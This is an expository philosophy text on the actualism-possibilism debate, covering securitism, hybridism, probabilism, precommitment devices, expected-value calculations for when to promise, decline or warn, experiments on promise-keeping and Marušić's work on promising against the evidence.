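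Whether an act is securable depends on the time. If the weak-willed professor accepts anyway, there will probably be a morning next week when deciding to write would lead her to write. From then on, writing is securable and she ought to do it.

### Whether securitism excuses bad character

Travis Timmerman in 2015 and Jean-Paul Vessel in 2016 objected that securitism, like actualism, lets people escape obligations because of their vices and sometimes requires them to do terrible things. Timmerman and Cohen repeat the objection.

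Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, illustrate it with Gabi, who has $500. If she doesn't spend it on herself today, she will be able to save three lives with it tomorrow just by intending to. But tomorrow she would buy a tablet instead, and nothing she can intend today would prevent this. Knowing all this and wanting to avoid doing wrong, she buys the tablet today.

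Securitists must say that buying the tablet tomorrow would be wrong but buying it today is permissible. If people don't deserve blame for permissible acts done from good motives, Gabi is blameless if she buys it today. Yet on either day she could go without a tablet so that three people would live. Timmerman and Swenson find it hard to believe that she deserves less blame for buying it today than for buying it tomorrow. They think actualists can repair their account of blame, and that possibilists have a comparable problem.

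Securitism at least excuses less than simple actualism does. Gabi can't say "I've decided not to save them", because she can change that decision. Her excuse has to be that no decision she could make today would last until tomorrow, and people tend to believe that about themselves too readily. But if it is true, securitists have to accept the excuse. A possibilist will object that Gabi could easily save them tomorrow and that all she lacks today is the willingness to do it.

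In 2012 Jacob Ross proposed an amendment to Portmore's view to avoid another odd result. Sally now has an impeccable character, but Satanists will kidnap and corrupt her. In five years she will still be able to refrain from killing, but no intention she forms now would make her do so. The best she can make sure of now is that she kills one person rather than two. Portmore's view implies that, as of now, her best permissible course includes killing one person, although when the day comes she ought to kill nobody. Ross says instead that an agent ought *at every time* to be doing the best she can at that time, taking as given only what isn't up to her then. So Sally already ought to kill nobody in five years. Likewise, the weak-willed professor still ought to decline today, but it is already true that if she accepts she ought to write. A defender of Portmore can reply that Sally can do nothing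 now to ensure that she kills nobody, so Ross has conceded too much to possibilism.

### Two oughts

Timmerman and Cohen's own proposal, *hybridism*, is that there are two "oughts". In their example, Ellen invites her friend Brandi to hear her play at a bar. Brandi could go and be supportive. But Ellen is a mediocre musician, and if Brandi went, she would get irritated and hurt Ellen's feelings. According to hybridism, Brandi *morally* ought to accept and *practically* ought to decline. She would meet all her obligations if she always did what she morally ought to do, while doing what she practically ought to do keeps her wrongdoing to a minimum, given her faults.

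The weak-willed professor thus morally ought to accept, and her weakness never cancels that obligation. But she practically ought to decline, so hybridists don't have to advise her to accept when that would lead to disaster. When she declines, she does something wrong to avoid doing something worse.

Others had already proposed more than one level of obligation. Goldman's 1978 paper has a primary obligation, which depends on what the agent can make sure of, and a secondary one, which takes her character as given. Michael McKinsey (1979) allowed any number of levels. Suppose Ben can press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively, or press none and kill nobody. If he presses the third, he violates three obligations: to press nothing, to press the first button and to press the second. If he presses the second, he violates only the first two.

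It isn't obvious that hybridism settles the dispute, because the professor still needs to know which "ought" to act on when she answers the student. If it is the practical one, an actualist can say that the dispute was always about that "ought". A possibilist can say that the practical "ought" is just the conditional obligation that Greenspan and Zimmerman had already accepted, namely that she ought to decline given that she won't write.

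Baker raises a difficulty for Jackson and Pargetter that also applies to hybridism. Bob has just lost a tennis match. He ought to shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he will hit the man if he goes near him, though he could stop himself. One guru tells Bob to walk away, and a sterner one tells him to shake hands without hitting anyone. The gurus seem to disagree, but if each is using a different "ought", they may both be right.

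Baker also says that anyone who posits an "ought" that doesn't guide action must explain what it is for, and he suggests an answer. People have some control over their tempers and their habits of delay, but advice should allow for the limits of that control. Blame encourages people to resist temptation and improve their self-control, so society has reason to hold them to a higher standard when blaming them than when advising them. The moral "ought" would then set the standard for blame. Procrastinate practically ought to tell the student no, but the student may still blame her for making herself someone who has to refuse. Without some such account, hybridism mostly just renames the two sides.

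### Another person, or the weather?

All these views depend on how much of her own future a person may take as given when she decides what to do. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum says an adviser may treat what someone will do as settled, but the person herself can't do so while deliberating. *Deliberative Openness and the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2015), a blog post, accepts this restriction for the decision someone is making now but not for her future behaviour. Securitists make much the same distinction.

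Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), also thinks that banning people from predicting their own choices would go too far. People know they are prone to procrastination, bad judgement or bouts of anger, and have a responsibility to manage these tendencies.

Louise (2009), in *I won't do it! Self-prediction, moral obligation and moral deliberation*, holds that an agent's future wrongdoing can affect what she objectively ought to do. Louise also holds that an agent may use predictions of her own wrongdoing when she deliberates, but only under certain conditions, because there is a real tension between predicting what one will do and deciding what to do.

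Baker thinks the tension goes deeper, because common-sense morality contradicts itself here. He finds it committed to all of the following:

- If Bob's temper would lead him to do something wrong, he has a decisive moral reason to stay away, unless that would sacrifice something more important.
- If he has a decisive moral reason to do something, then doing it is right, unless he can't meet all his obligations.
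- A wrong act doesn't become right because he would otherwise freely do something worse.
- Bob can meet all his obligations.

The first, second and fourth commitments together imply that Bob may rudely walk away, while the third implies that he may not. Baker concludes that showing that actualism or possibilism has absurd consequences proves little, since any consistent view will conflict with one of these commitments. Securitists would have to give up the third whenever Bob can't now make sure of keeping his temper.

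Baker adapts an example of Louise's to show how hard that is. Sarah can stop an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. She is afraid of spiders but still free to hold on. If she tried, she would give up and run, and everybody would die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half the workers will survive. The alarm looks like the only sensible choice, but Baker says Sarah can't justify letting half her co-workers die on the grounds that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

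Baker prefers to treat self-control as an imperfect skill. Someone who can "sort of" hit a bullseye is fully free only to throw the dart as well as he can. Similarly, Bob is fully free to breathe deeply and try to calm down, which may not work, so shaking hands really is a gamble. Baker prefers this to Louise's suggestion that agency comes in degrees, because it is unclear what obligation a partial freedom would create; "You kind of must tell the truth" sounds wrong. A drawback of his solution is that people who give in to temptation were never, strictly speaking, free to resist.

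Baker also considers a solution that treats Bob's later self as literally a different agent, whom the present Bob should keep away from other people. He thinks this gets prudence wrong. If my later self is someone else, looking after him becomes a moral matter, and we would expect settling for second best in planning our own lives to trouble us as much as it does in moral cases, but most people find it less troubling.

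The comparison with the weather fails for a different reason. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, points out that some things are beyond our influence, whether or not we are certain of them. If you have a 30 percent chance of developing a disease and nothing you do will change it, you can only plan around it. But you can influence a later decision of your own, even if you are certain how it will go. You may be sure that you will marry your partner, but the wedding still depends on your deciding to, and being sure is no reason not to decide. So Hieronymi doesn't think that using a prediction about yourself is wrong in itself. The trouble in Procrastinate's case is that he predicts a decision he already thinks is bad.

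It is more plausible to treat the later self as another person when planning, but then we should accept the limits that apply to planning around other people. Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, argue that if you may not steal something small to stop somebody else from stealing something large, you may not do it to stop yourself either. By the same reasoning, a murderer may not kill one person today to stop himself from killing ten tomorrow.

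Schwenkler and Bierson base this on a distinction they take from Elizabeth Anscombe. "You can't move that, the shelf would fall" gives a reason to weigh against others. "You can't castle, you've already moved your king" rules the move out, however much it would help you win. They hold that promises work like rules of chess, though with exceptions for serious enough reasons. Before Procrastinate promises to write the review, he may count his likely failure as a reason to decline. Once he has accepted, he may not drop the review for a more interesting project on the grounds that he is more likely to finish that project. But a gambling addict who has promised to attend a party, and then learns that it is in a casino, may be justified in staying away if going could lead him to ruin his family.

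White proposes a different limit, under which people may not use their own expected wrongdoing to get benefits they would have to give up if they were better people. His example is Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre reasons that he will betray his friend's secret eventually, so he may as well do it now, while it will impress the popular crowd. Telling for that reason is plainly wrong, but White thinks Pierre could be justified in telling now if he would otherwise tell later, when it would do his friend far more damage. This limit only partly helps with Gabi's case. She would violate it if she bought the tablet because she wants it, but she says she is buying it only to avoid doing something worse.

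### Binding the later self

So far the weak-willed professor has had two choices, to accept and fail or to decline. Hieronymi thinks it is usually better to find a way of making yourself do what you have most reason to do. Declining is the next-best strategy. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Similarly, the professor could make a side bet that he will finish the review.

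Suppose the professor gives a colleague $500 when she accepts, and the colleague will keep it unless the student has the review by Friday. The professor hates losing money, so she would write the review if she paid the deposit, and she can pay it this afternoon. Accepting, paying the deposit and writing is therefore securable, although accepting and writing without the deposit was not. If the trouble and worry of the deposit reduce the value of accepting and writing by 1, from 10 to 9, this course is still better than declining, which is worth 6, so securitists now tell her to accept. If they reduced it by more than 4, she should still decline.

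A simple actualist who compares the same three answers would agree, because accepting with the deposit would in fact lead to the best result. The best course she *could* carry out is to accept and write without any deposit, which is worth the full 10. Possibilists must therefore say, awkwardly, that she ought not to pay the deposit, although without it she will write nothing. They can add that she ought to pay it *given* that she would otherwise fail, but that is again a conditional obligation.

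Some devices give the later self a stronger motive but leave her the choice. Examples are a deposit and a deadline with consequences, such as a Thursday meeting at which she must take the student through her comments. Other devices secure the result whatever she later chooses. She could give the paper to a reliable colleague today, with instructions to write the comments if hers haven't arrived by Wednesday. This makes sure that the student gets comments, but not that the professor writes them, so she can safely promise "you'll have comments by Friday" but not "I'll write them myself".

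Whatever the device, she has to put it in place now. If she merely intends to arrange a deposit next week, she is relying on the same later self who was going to put off the review. Schwenkler and Bierson say that a professor whose job obliges her to help the student should say yes and *immediately* set up whatever will hold her to it. If nothing would, they think she should resign. If the student comes from another university and she has no such duty, she may simply decline. (An AI system can do something similar if it sets up the later action before telling the user that it will happen.)

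Devices also limit the excuse that securitism gives to people like Gabi. If she could hand the $500 to a friend today, with instructions to spend it tomorrow on saving the three people, saving them would be securable today and she would be obligated to do it. Her excuse holds only because she has no such arrangement available in the story. In ordinary life, people usually do, so a securitist should ask what a person could set up today before agreeing that the person can't be relied on tomorrow.

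Hieronymi thinks that even someone who binds herself successfully has a defect, since she can't simply count on herself to do later what she now thinks best. But such a person needn't be pretending that the later decision isn't hers. Hieronymi imagines paying neuroscientists to make sure, through a chip in her brain, that she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. At breakfast she sees the rain and decides to stay on the couch, still confident that the neuroscientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes, a decision she still had to make even though she had predicted it and paid for it.

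Real deposits are less dependable than the neuroscientists. With $500 at stake, the professor might write nine reviews out of ten instead of one in four. Portmore's test depends on whether she *would* write if she now formed the right intentions, and we can say only that she probably would.

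## What changes when failure is likely rather than certain?

In the standard case, it is a fact that the professor would accept and then not write. A professor who has paid a deposit and keeps her word nine times in ten doesn't fit that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nearly everyone in the debate writes as if there were facts about what an agent would do, probably because this makes the cases easier to describe, but that the debate doesn't need them.

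This professor can't use simple actualism to decide which requests to accept. It implies that she ought to accept the nine in ten for which she would write if she accepted, and decline the tenth, but she can't tell them apart when a student asks. She needs a rule that takes the chance of failure into account, and philosophers have proposed two, which differ over whose failures count.

### Probabilism

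Cohen and Timmerman (2023) argue in *Probabilism* that there are no facts about what anyone would freely do later. They follow the philosopher Helen Steward in holding that to act freely is to settle a question that was open until then. If it is already true today that Procrastinate will put off the review on Thursday, she has nothing left to settle on Thursday, so she doesn't put it off freely. The same goes for what she *would* do on Thursday if she accepted. Deterministic laws of nature could make such a claim true in advance, but on this view they would also take away her freedom. Before Thursday, it can be true only that she has some chance of writing, greater than 0 and less than 1.

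This seems to conflict with logic, since she will either write on Thursday or not. Cohen and Timmerman reply that "she writes on Thursday" and "she refrains on Thursday" are both false until then, because each describes a single future and several are still possible. Logic requires only that either "she writes" or "it is not the case that she writes" be true. The second is true today, but it doesn't mean she will refrain.

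Their positive view, *probabilism*, is that an agent ought to do whichever of the acts open to her next has the highest expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its chance of occurring. The rule applies only to her next free choice, and she applies it again when she reaches a later one.

In their main example, Stella is supposed to give Bob two injections, one after the other. If she gave the first, there would be a 10 percent chance that she would freely go on to give the second. Three versions of the case differ in what is at stake:

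| | Both injections | Only the first | Neither | Expected value of starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first alone harms Bob | 10 | −10 | 0 | −8 |
| The first alone kills Bob | 10 | −10,000 | 0 | −8,999 |
| The first alone kills Bob, who will otherwise die tomorrow | 10 | −10,000 | −9,999 | −8,999 |

Probabilists tell Stella not to start in the first two versions, but to start in the third, where Bob has almost nothing to lose. That matches what most people would say. If it were a settled fact that she would stop after the first injection, actualists would tell her never to start, even when Bob is about to die anyway. Possibilists would tell her always to start, even when she would probably kill a man who would otherwise have lived.

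With the values used earlier, accepting the review is worth 9 to a professor who keeps her word nine times in ten (0.9 × 10), and declining is worth 6, so she ought to accept. A professor who keeps her word one time in four gets only 2.5 from accepting, so she ought to decline. *Probabilism* needs only one "ought" for both advice and blame. According to the paper, hybridism, which has two "oughts", would be preferable if there were settled facts about what people would freely do.

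Critics of actualism complained that it excuses people from obligations because they have a bad character. Cohen and Timmerman answer that if Stella is certain to stop after the first injection, she can't freely give the second, and nobody is obligated to do what she can't. But this answer covers only certain failure, since a Stella with a 10 percent chance of giving the second injection can give it. In the first version of her case, starting has positive expected value only if that chance is above one half. Probabilism therefore excuses people by degrees, because a doctor with a 60 percent chance ought to start and one with a 40 percent chance ought not to, although the only difference between them may be that the second cares less about her patients.

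The theory of freedom behind probabilism is also controversial. Some philosophers who agree that free choices require an open future deny that such choices have definite objective probabilities. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on this theory. Even if it is already settled whether Procrastinate would write, an actualist can weigh the outcomes in the same way to work out what Procrastinate *subjectively* ought to do, using her failure rate to estimate the chance that she would write.

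### Prospective possibilism

Michael Zimmerman also makes obligations depend on probabilities, but he remains a possibilist. He once held that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, but changed his mind because of medical cases like this one from Littlejohn's *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*. A doctor knows that drug B will partly cure her patient (worth 40). She also knows that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely (worth 50) and the other would kill him (worth −100), but she can't tell which is which. Guessing between A and C is worth −25 on average. Any conscientious doctor would give B, though she knows it isn't the best drug. Zimmerman concludes that she really ought to give B, because an agent ought to do what is *prospectively* best, meaning best given her evidence.

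He worked out a possibilist version of this idea in a 2008 book and defended it again in 2017. In plain words, the definition that the review of *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives is this:

> An agent ought to do an act if and only if she can either do it or refrain from it, and for every complete course of action open to her that leaves the act out, there is another that includes it and has better prospects, given her evidence.

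Zimmerman's final version ranks courses of action by what the agent attempts in them, since she may try and not succeed.

Under this rule, Procrastinate has to allow for the chance that her computer will break down or that the student will ignore her comments, but not for the chance that she will freely put the review off. She could keep working on it, and she must compare doing so with declining. So an agent that keeps nine promises in ten has to know why it breaks the tenth. Suppose a professor makes a hundred promises and breaks five because she falls ill and five because she can't be bothered. A probabilist puts her chance of success at 90 percent. Zimmerman would put it at 95 percent, because that is the share she would keep if she always made the effort.

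Littlejohn devised a case to show what is wrong with leaving out the other five. You have a sick patient and can travel north or south. The southern road leads to a healer who will partly cure her, an outcome worth 8. The northern road could take you to Miracle Max, who would cure her completely, which is worth 36. But hundreds of thousands of people have gone north to find him, and along the way every one of them forgot where he lives. They then took a longer route to the first healer, an outcome worth only 6. Half the experts say the travellers forgot through their own fault, by giving in to temptations along the road. The other half say the healer's henchmen muddled their minds.

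Going north will almost certainly get you 6, and going south will get you 8, so you should clearly go south. Prospective possibilism seems to imply that you should go north. If the experts who blame temptation are right, you *could* resist and reach Max, which is worth 36. If the others are right, you can get only 6. Each possibility has a probability of one half, so the average for going north is 21, far more than 8. Littlejohn thinks that Zimmerman can't count the probability of giving in without turning his view into a version of actualism, and sees no good way to repair it.

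Zimmerman can still say that you have a conditional obligation to go south, given that you would give in, but this helps the traveller at the fork no more than it helped Procrastinate.

It is also unclear which facts about herself an agent's evidence includes. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Zimmerman ties obligation to "available" evidence but admits he has little to say about what available evidence is. Littlejohn shows why this matters with the example of a doctor who is bad at mathematics. She can give a safe drug worth 40 or pick one of two others, one that cures (worth 80) and one that kills (worth −200). Her old statistics professor offers to tell her which one cures if she solves a probability problem. If she gets it wrong, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell her the truth.

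The doctor has all the information she needs to solve the problem, so solving it and giving the drug the professor names looks prospectively best. But if she gets such problems right only half the time, the professor will tell her the truth three times in four, and following him is worth only 10 on average. Following him beats the safe drug only if she is right more than about 71 percent of the time. Littlejohn considers counting her confidence in her answer as evidence, but worries that overconfident doctors would then be obligated to take foolish risks. A record of her past answers would be better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how sure she feels. A possibilist can accept that record too, since getting a problem wrong isn't a choice.

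### When to decline, warn or promise outright

So far the professor has had only two possible answers, but she could also say, "I'll try, but I've let people down before, so line up someone else." This is a *qualified promise*, one given with a warning, a condition or a stated chance of failure. Its expected value is easy to work out, but whether it is a morally good kind of promise is a separate question.

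If we multiply the earlier values by ten, a kept promise is worth 100, a refusal 60, and an unqualified promise that the professor breaks 0. We also assume that a student who has been warned arranges a backup reader. This reduces the value of the outcome by 10, but the reader's comments are worth 60 if the professor fails. We call the chance that the professor keeps her word *p*.

- Declining is worth 60, whatever *p* is.
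- An unqualified promise is worth 100*p*.
- A qualified promise is worth 90 if she keeps it (100 − 10) and 50 if she doesn't (60 − 10). On average, that is 90*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 + 40*p*.

| Chance of keeping | Decline | Qualified promise | Unqualified promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 10 |
| 25% | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| 80% | 60 | 82 | 80 |
| 90% | 60 | 86 | 90 |

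A qualified promise beats declining when 50 + 40*p* is more than 60, so *p* must be above 0.25. An unqualified promise beats a qualified one when 100*p* is more than 50 + 40*p*, so *p* must be above about 0.83. The professor should therefore decline if she keeps fewer than a quarter of her promises, promise with a warning if she keeps between a quarter and five-sixths, and promise outright if she keeps more. Procrastinate, who has written five reviews out of twenty, is exactly on the lower boundary.

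The backup works like insurance, which explains the upper boundary. It subtracts 10 in every case and adds 60 when the professor fails, so it is worth arranging only if she fails more than one time in six. If she is more reliable than that and still warns everyone, she burdens her students with backups they mostly don't need.

These values count only the review and its consequences. A broken promise also wrongs the student and may damage trust in the professor's word. Suppose breaking an unqualified promise lowers the value of the outcome by a further 20. The unqualified promise is then worth 100*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 120*p* − 20, and it beats the qualified one only when *p* is above 0.875. A professor at 90 percent should still promise outright, because the unqualified promise is worth 88 and the qualified one 86, but one at 85 percent should now give a warning.

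That calculation assumes that failing after a warning brings no such loss. If it also brings a loss of 20, the upper boundary drops back to 0.83, because she loses the same amount by failing whether or not she gave a warning. The lower boundary rises from 0.25 to 0.5, because declining is now safer than promising with a warning. How often an unreliable agent should refuse therefore depends heavily on how much a warning reduces the wrong.

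If arranging a backup reduces the value of the outcome by 24 or more, a qualified promise is never the best answer. The professor should then decline if the chance of following through is below 60 percent, and promise outright if it is higher. The same is true if no backup is available, or if the student doesn't believe the warning and arranges nothing.

#### Why a possibilist won't treat *p* as given

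Possibilists can accept this arithmetic for failures that aren't up to the professor, but they object to letting *p* include her own choices. If her only failures are failures of will, she can promise outright and write, which is worth 100. The best course that includes a warning is worth 90, and declining is worth 60. For possibilists, then, she ought to promise outright whether her record is nine in ten or one in four.

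The idea behind this, as *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* puts it, is that when a choice is the agent's to make, her only question is what the right choice would be. Someone who consults her failure rate seems to be asking a different question. She can also abuse the answer, because if a low *p* excuses her from promising, she has one less reason to improve, and her record will be no better next time.

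When a professor with Procrastinate's record promises outright, the student gets 25 on average, when "no" would have been worth 60. The student is worse off because she treated the choice as entirely open. The possibilist has a stronger case if the professor could do something today to raise *p*, because she should then not rely only on the table's figure for the old *p*. For example, a deposit that raises *p* from 0.25 to 0.9 raises the value of an outright promise from 25 to 90, before subtracting the cost of the deposit.

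### What a single failure rate hides

Suppose an agent keeps 95 percent of its commitments and makes twenty in a month. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that it keeps all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The same is true of a single job with twenty such steps, if failing any step ruins the job. With the values above, the agent could promise any one of these outright, but it should give a warning before promising all twenty. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping all twenty, it would have to keep each one about 99.5 percent of the time.

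Failures often have a common cause, though. The agent might miss every commitment in months when it is ill and none in other months. If it is ill one month in twenty, it still keeps 95 percent of its commitments, but it now also keeps all twenty of a month's commitments in 95 percent of months. A promisee can't tell from the failure rate alone whether an agent's failures come together or are spread out. Someone who needs all twenty things done would much rather rely on an agent whose failures come together, while someone who could cope with one failure but not twenty at once would prefer an agent whose failures are spread out.

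Whether trying again helps also depends on whether the attempts fail for the same reason. An agent that checks its work and tries once more after a failure will succeed 99.75 percent of the time, if its attempts are independent and the check never misses a failure. Its chance of keeping all twenty commitments then rises from 36 percent to 95 percent. If the check catches only half of the failures, the chance rises to 59 percent.

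Retrying and checking don't help if the failures are *systematic*, meaning that whatever caused the first attempt to fail will also cause the second to fail. A reviewer who has misunderstood a paper's main theorem won't understand it by rereading her own comments, and she may well pass them as correct because she checks them with the same misunderstanding. It is then more useful to ask a different person or use a different method. An agent therefore can't work out how often it will succeed within three attempts from its first-attempt success rate alone, and has to measure that separately.

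An average success rate can also be wrong for the task at hand. Suppose nine-tenths of the requests an agent receives are for short work, which it completes 99 percent of the time, and one-tenth are for long work, which it completes 9 percent of the time. It keeps 90 percent of its commitments overall, but no single request has a 90 percent chance of success. If it relied on the average, it would promise everything outright and break 91 percent of its promises on the long work, which may be the ones people care about most. It should promise the short work outright and decline the long work.

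Splitting the record into narrower kinds of task helps, but leaves fewer past cases of each kind. An agent that has kept eighteen of twenty commitments appears to be 90 percent reliable, but an agent whose true rate was 80 percent would do at least that well about one time in five. In the example above, this kind of mistake does little harm, because at 80 percent the unqualified promise is worth only 2 less than the qualified one. It would do much more harm if a broken promise led to someone's death.

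### Does promising make an agent more likely to act?

The calculations so far use the same *p* for every kind of promise, but a promise's wording may change *p*. Suppose the professor would keep an unqualified promise 80 percent of the time and a qualified one only 70 percent, because the warning gives her an excuse. The unqualified promise is then worth 80 and the qualified one 78. If she would keep either one 80 percent of the time, the qualified promise would be worth more, at 82.

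Economists use a *trust game* to study whether promises change behaviour. One player can gain by trusting another, who may then cheat. In 2006 Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let the player who would be trusted send a message first, and such messages made those players more trustworthy. They attributed this to guilt, since a promise raises the other player's expectations and the promisor would feel worse about disappointing them.

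In 2008 Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises to avoid disappointing the hopes they have raised. He used a game in which one player decides how to treat another. Some of the deciding players had a partner who had received a promise from somebody else, and they could tell whether that promise had raised the partner's hopes. They treated partners with raised hopes no better than the others. Vanberg concluded that people keep promises because they care about keeping their own word.

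*Promises as Commitments* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2012) tested this more directly by having people write promises that nobody received. The experiment put 216 students at Tilburg University into pairs of a writer and a partner. If the partner chose not to trust the writer, both got €5. If the partner trusted the writer, the writer could either take €14 and leave the partner nothing, or cooperate by taking €10 and rolling a die that gave the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. A partner who got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the writer had cheated or rolled badly.

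Before the game, each writer could send the partner a message saying anything that didn't reveal who they were. The experimenters then drew lots, delivered half of the messages and replaced the rest with blank sheets. Writers knew whether their own message had arrived when they decided whether to cooperate. These are the numbers who did:

| | Wrote a promise | Wrote no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Message delivered | 20 of 34 (59%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
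| Message not delivered | 14 of 36 (39%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Among writers whose messages never arrived, 39 percent of those who had promised cooperated, compared with 11 percent of those who hadn't. An undelivered promise can't have raised anyone's expectations, and writers who had made one didn't think their partners expected more of them. Ismayilov and Potters take this as evidence that people feel bound by having promised, whether or not anyone relies on it. When messages arrived, the gap was 14 percentage points, too small to be statistically significant with so few people.

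Delivery had a large effect of its own. Even writers who had promised nothing cooperated more often if their message arrived. Ismayilov and Potters hadn't expected this, and suggest that a sheet of paper passing from one person to the other may make the two feel closer.

The comparison between writers who promised and those who didn't is weakened by the fact that they chose whether to promise. A random draw decided whose message arrived, so the effect of delivery is real. But people who already meant to cooperate may have been more likely to promise, in which case the promise would predict cooperation without causing it.

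Ismayilov and Potters reply that this explanation still requires some people to dislike breaking a promise that nobody has read. Their results suggest that some writers made no promise and cooperated only if their message arrived. Promising would have made these writers' partners more likely to trust them, so they should have promised if they didn't mind breaking the promise when the message was lost.

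This is a good reason to think that unread promises influence some people, as long as the writers had thought the game through that carefully. It doesn't show how much of the gap between 39 and 11 percent the promises caused. An agent deciding whether to promise needs to know this, because if honest people simply promise more often and that explains the gap, promising won't make a less honest person more reliable.

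Of the partners who received a promise, 76 percent trusted the writer, compared with 55 percent of those who received a message without a promise and 31 percent of those who received a blank sheet. Trusting a cooperative writer earned a partner €10 on average, while not trusting guaranteed €5, so trusting had the higher expected payoff only if more than half of writers cooperated. Writers whose promises were delivered were slightly above that threshold, with 59 percent cooperating and the rest breaking their promises. Writers who had sent a message without a promise were below it.

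The students made their promises and choices within one session of about an hour, so the game tested whether they would resist an extra €4. It didn't test whether a promise still has force a week later, when the professor has forgotten how the student looked when the promise was made.

With a language model, a developer could avoid the selection problem by randomly choosing which runs begin with "I'll do this" and comparing how often the model finishes the task with and without those words.

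## Can a promise be honest when the evidence says it may be broken?

A professor who keeps nine promises in ten should promise the review outright if she goes by expected value. But when she tells the student "I'll write it", she is making a promise that she thinks has a one-in-ten chance of being broken. If she were equally sure about tomorrow's weather, she would say "probably". She needs to know whether she can honestly leave that word out of her promise.

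Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, gives a more painful case. The person you love is leaving to fight in a war overseas, and you are wondering whether to promise to wait. You know that people tend to break such promises, and an impartial outsider would doubt that you'll keep yours. If you promise anyway, you are *promising against the evidence*, which means promising to do something despite evidence of a significant chance that you won't.

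### Insincere or irrational

Do you believe, as you promise, that you will wait? If you do, your belief goes against your evidence, which seems irrational. If you don't, you are saying "I'll wait for you" without believing it, which seems insincere. Either way, you risk misleading someone who is about to rely on you. The dilemma rests on two principles, which Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, puts roughly like this:

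- *The evidentialist principle.* If you have evidence that something is likely to be false, you shouldn't believe it.
- *The sincerity condition.* Your promise is sincere only if you believe that you will do what you are promising.

"Likely" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. A train with a 66 percent chance of being on time will probably be on time, but you would still go against the evidence by believing outright that it will be. So the dilemma applies to people who will probably keep their promises, as well as to people like Procrastinate.

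Many philosophers would reject the sincerity condition, because they think a sincere promisor only has to *intend* to do what she promises. Marušić replies that "I promise to wait" and "I will wait, I promise" are two ways of making the same promise. The second includes the statement "I will wait", and nobody can sincerely state what they don't believe. He also argues that moderate confidence isn't enough. In his train example, someone who is 66 percent confident can't sincerely say "The train will be on time", and it would be strange if the same confidence were enough for a wedding vow.

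Ordinary speech supports him. "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will" sounds absurd, and Beddor, in *Moorean Promises*, reports that speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese find similar sentences just as bad. But "I intend to finish by Friday, but I don't know whether I'll manage it" sounds fine. Someone who promises seems to vouch for the future in a way that someone who only states an intention doesn't. Beddor concludes that you should promise only what you *know* you will do, which is a stricter view than Marušić's.

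On a view that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, people can know what they will do simply by deciding to do it. If you decide to go to the park this afternoon, you know that you'll go, without inferring it from your habit of going every Wednesday. Marušić thinks such knowledge doesn't resolve the dilemma, because evidence of likely failure takes it away. Suppose you do a long calculation correctly by hand, and then learn that an equally good mathematician got a different answer. You no longer know the result, even though yours was right. Similarly, someone who knows how often lovers fail to wait doesn't know that she will wait, however firmly she has decided to.

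A simpler escape is *evidentialism about promising*, the view that you may promise only what your evidence supports believing you will do. Anyone who follows this rule avoids the dilemma, because she never promises against the evidence. Marušić thinks the price is too high. A couple who knew the divorce rate, and had no evidence that set them apart from other couples, couldn't make their wedding vows. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he adds that the rule misrepresents our reasons for acting. It can be tremendously important to resist a temptation even if we aren't in a position to predict that we will. (An evidentialist can answer that the rule restricts only what we promise, and that our reasons for resisting the temptation are as strong as ever.)

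### Deciding what you will do, and predicting it

Marušić's own solution is to give up the evidentialist principle for beliefs about our own acts, when those acts are up to us. Applied to the soldier's lover, the argument goes as follows:

1. Waiting is *up to you* if the only way you would fail, in any situation worth considering, is by ceasing to try.
2. If waiting is up to you, you can settle whether you *will* wait by settling whether *to* wait.
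3. You settle whether to wait by weighing your reasons for waiting, such as how much the relationship matters to you.
4. Your belief that you will wait therefore rests on a decision, and we should judge it by the reasons for that decision.
5. If those reasons are good enough, you can rationally believe that you will wait, and sincerely promise it, even though your evidence points the other way.

Rioux, who rejects this argument, explains the idea behind it in *Hope* by distinguishing two aims a belief can have. Most beliefs aim to reflect how things are, but a belief about what you will do, when it comes from a decision, aims at something you are going to *make* true. This doesn't license believing whatever would be pleasant or useful. A sick person who would recover faster if she felt sure of recovering has a reason to want that belief. The lover's reasons, by contrast, are reasons to wait,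 and the belief comes with the decision to wait. The photographer at a wedding has made no such decision about the couple's future, and Marušić thinks he should go by the divorce rate.

Suppose the soldier asks, "Will you wait for me?" and the lover answers, "Most people in my position don't, so I doubt it." She talks as if she had to wait and see whether she will be faithful, although she could settle the question herself. Marušić thinks her answer comes close to *bad faith*, Jean-Paul Sartre's name for the ways in which people deny their own freedom.

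In the interview with Marshall, Marušić discusses a marathon that allots its places by lottery. You would like to run, and you have an 80 percent chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80 percent chance of running. A bookmaker would multiply the two and put your chance of running at 64 percent. Marušić says that you should treat the two chances differently. You can't decide to win the lottery, so you decide to run *if* you get a place. But you can't decide to run if you run, so the second 80 percent can't enter your decision as a condition. He thinks it still matters, and says that people who make decisions without regard to their chances of success are stupid. On his view, you should use it to judge how hard the race will be, and so whether it's worth attempting and how long to train, but not to predict whether you will run.

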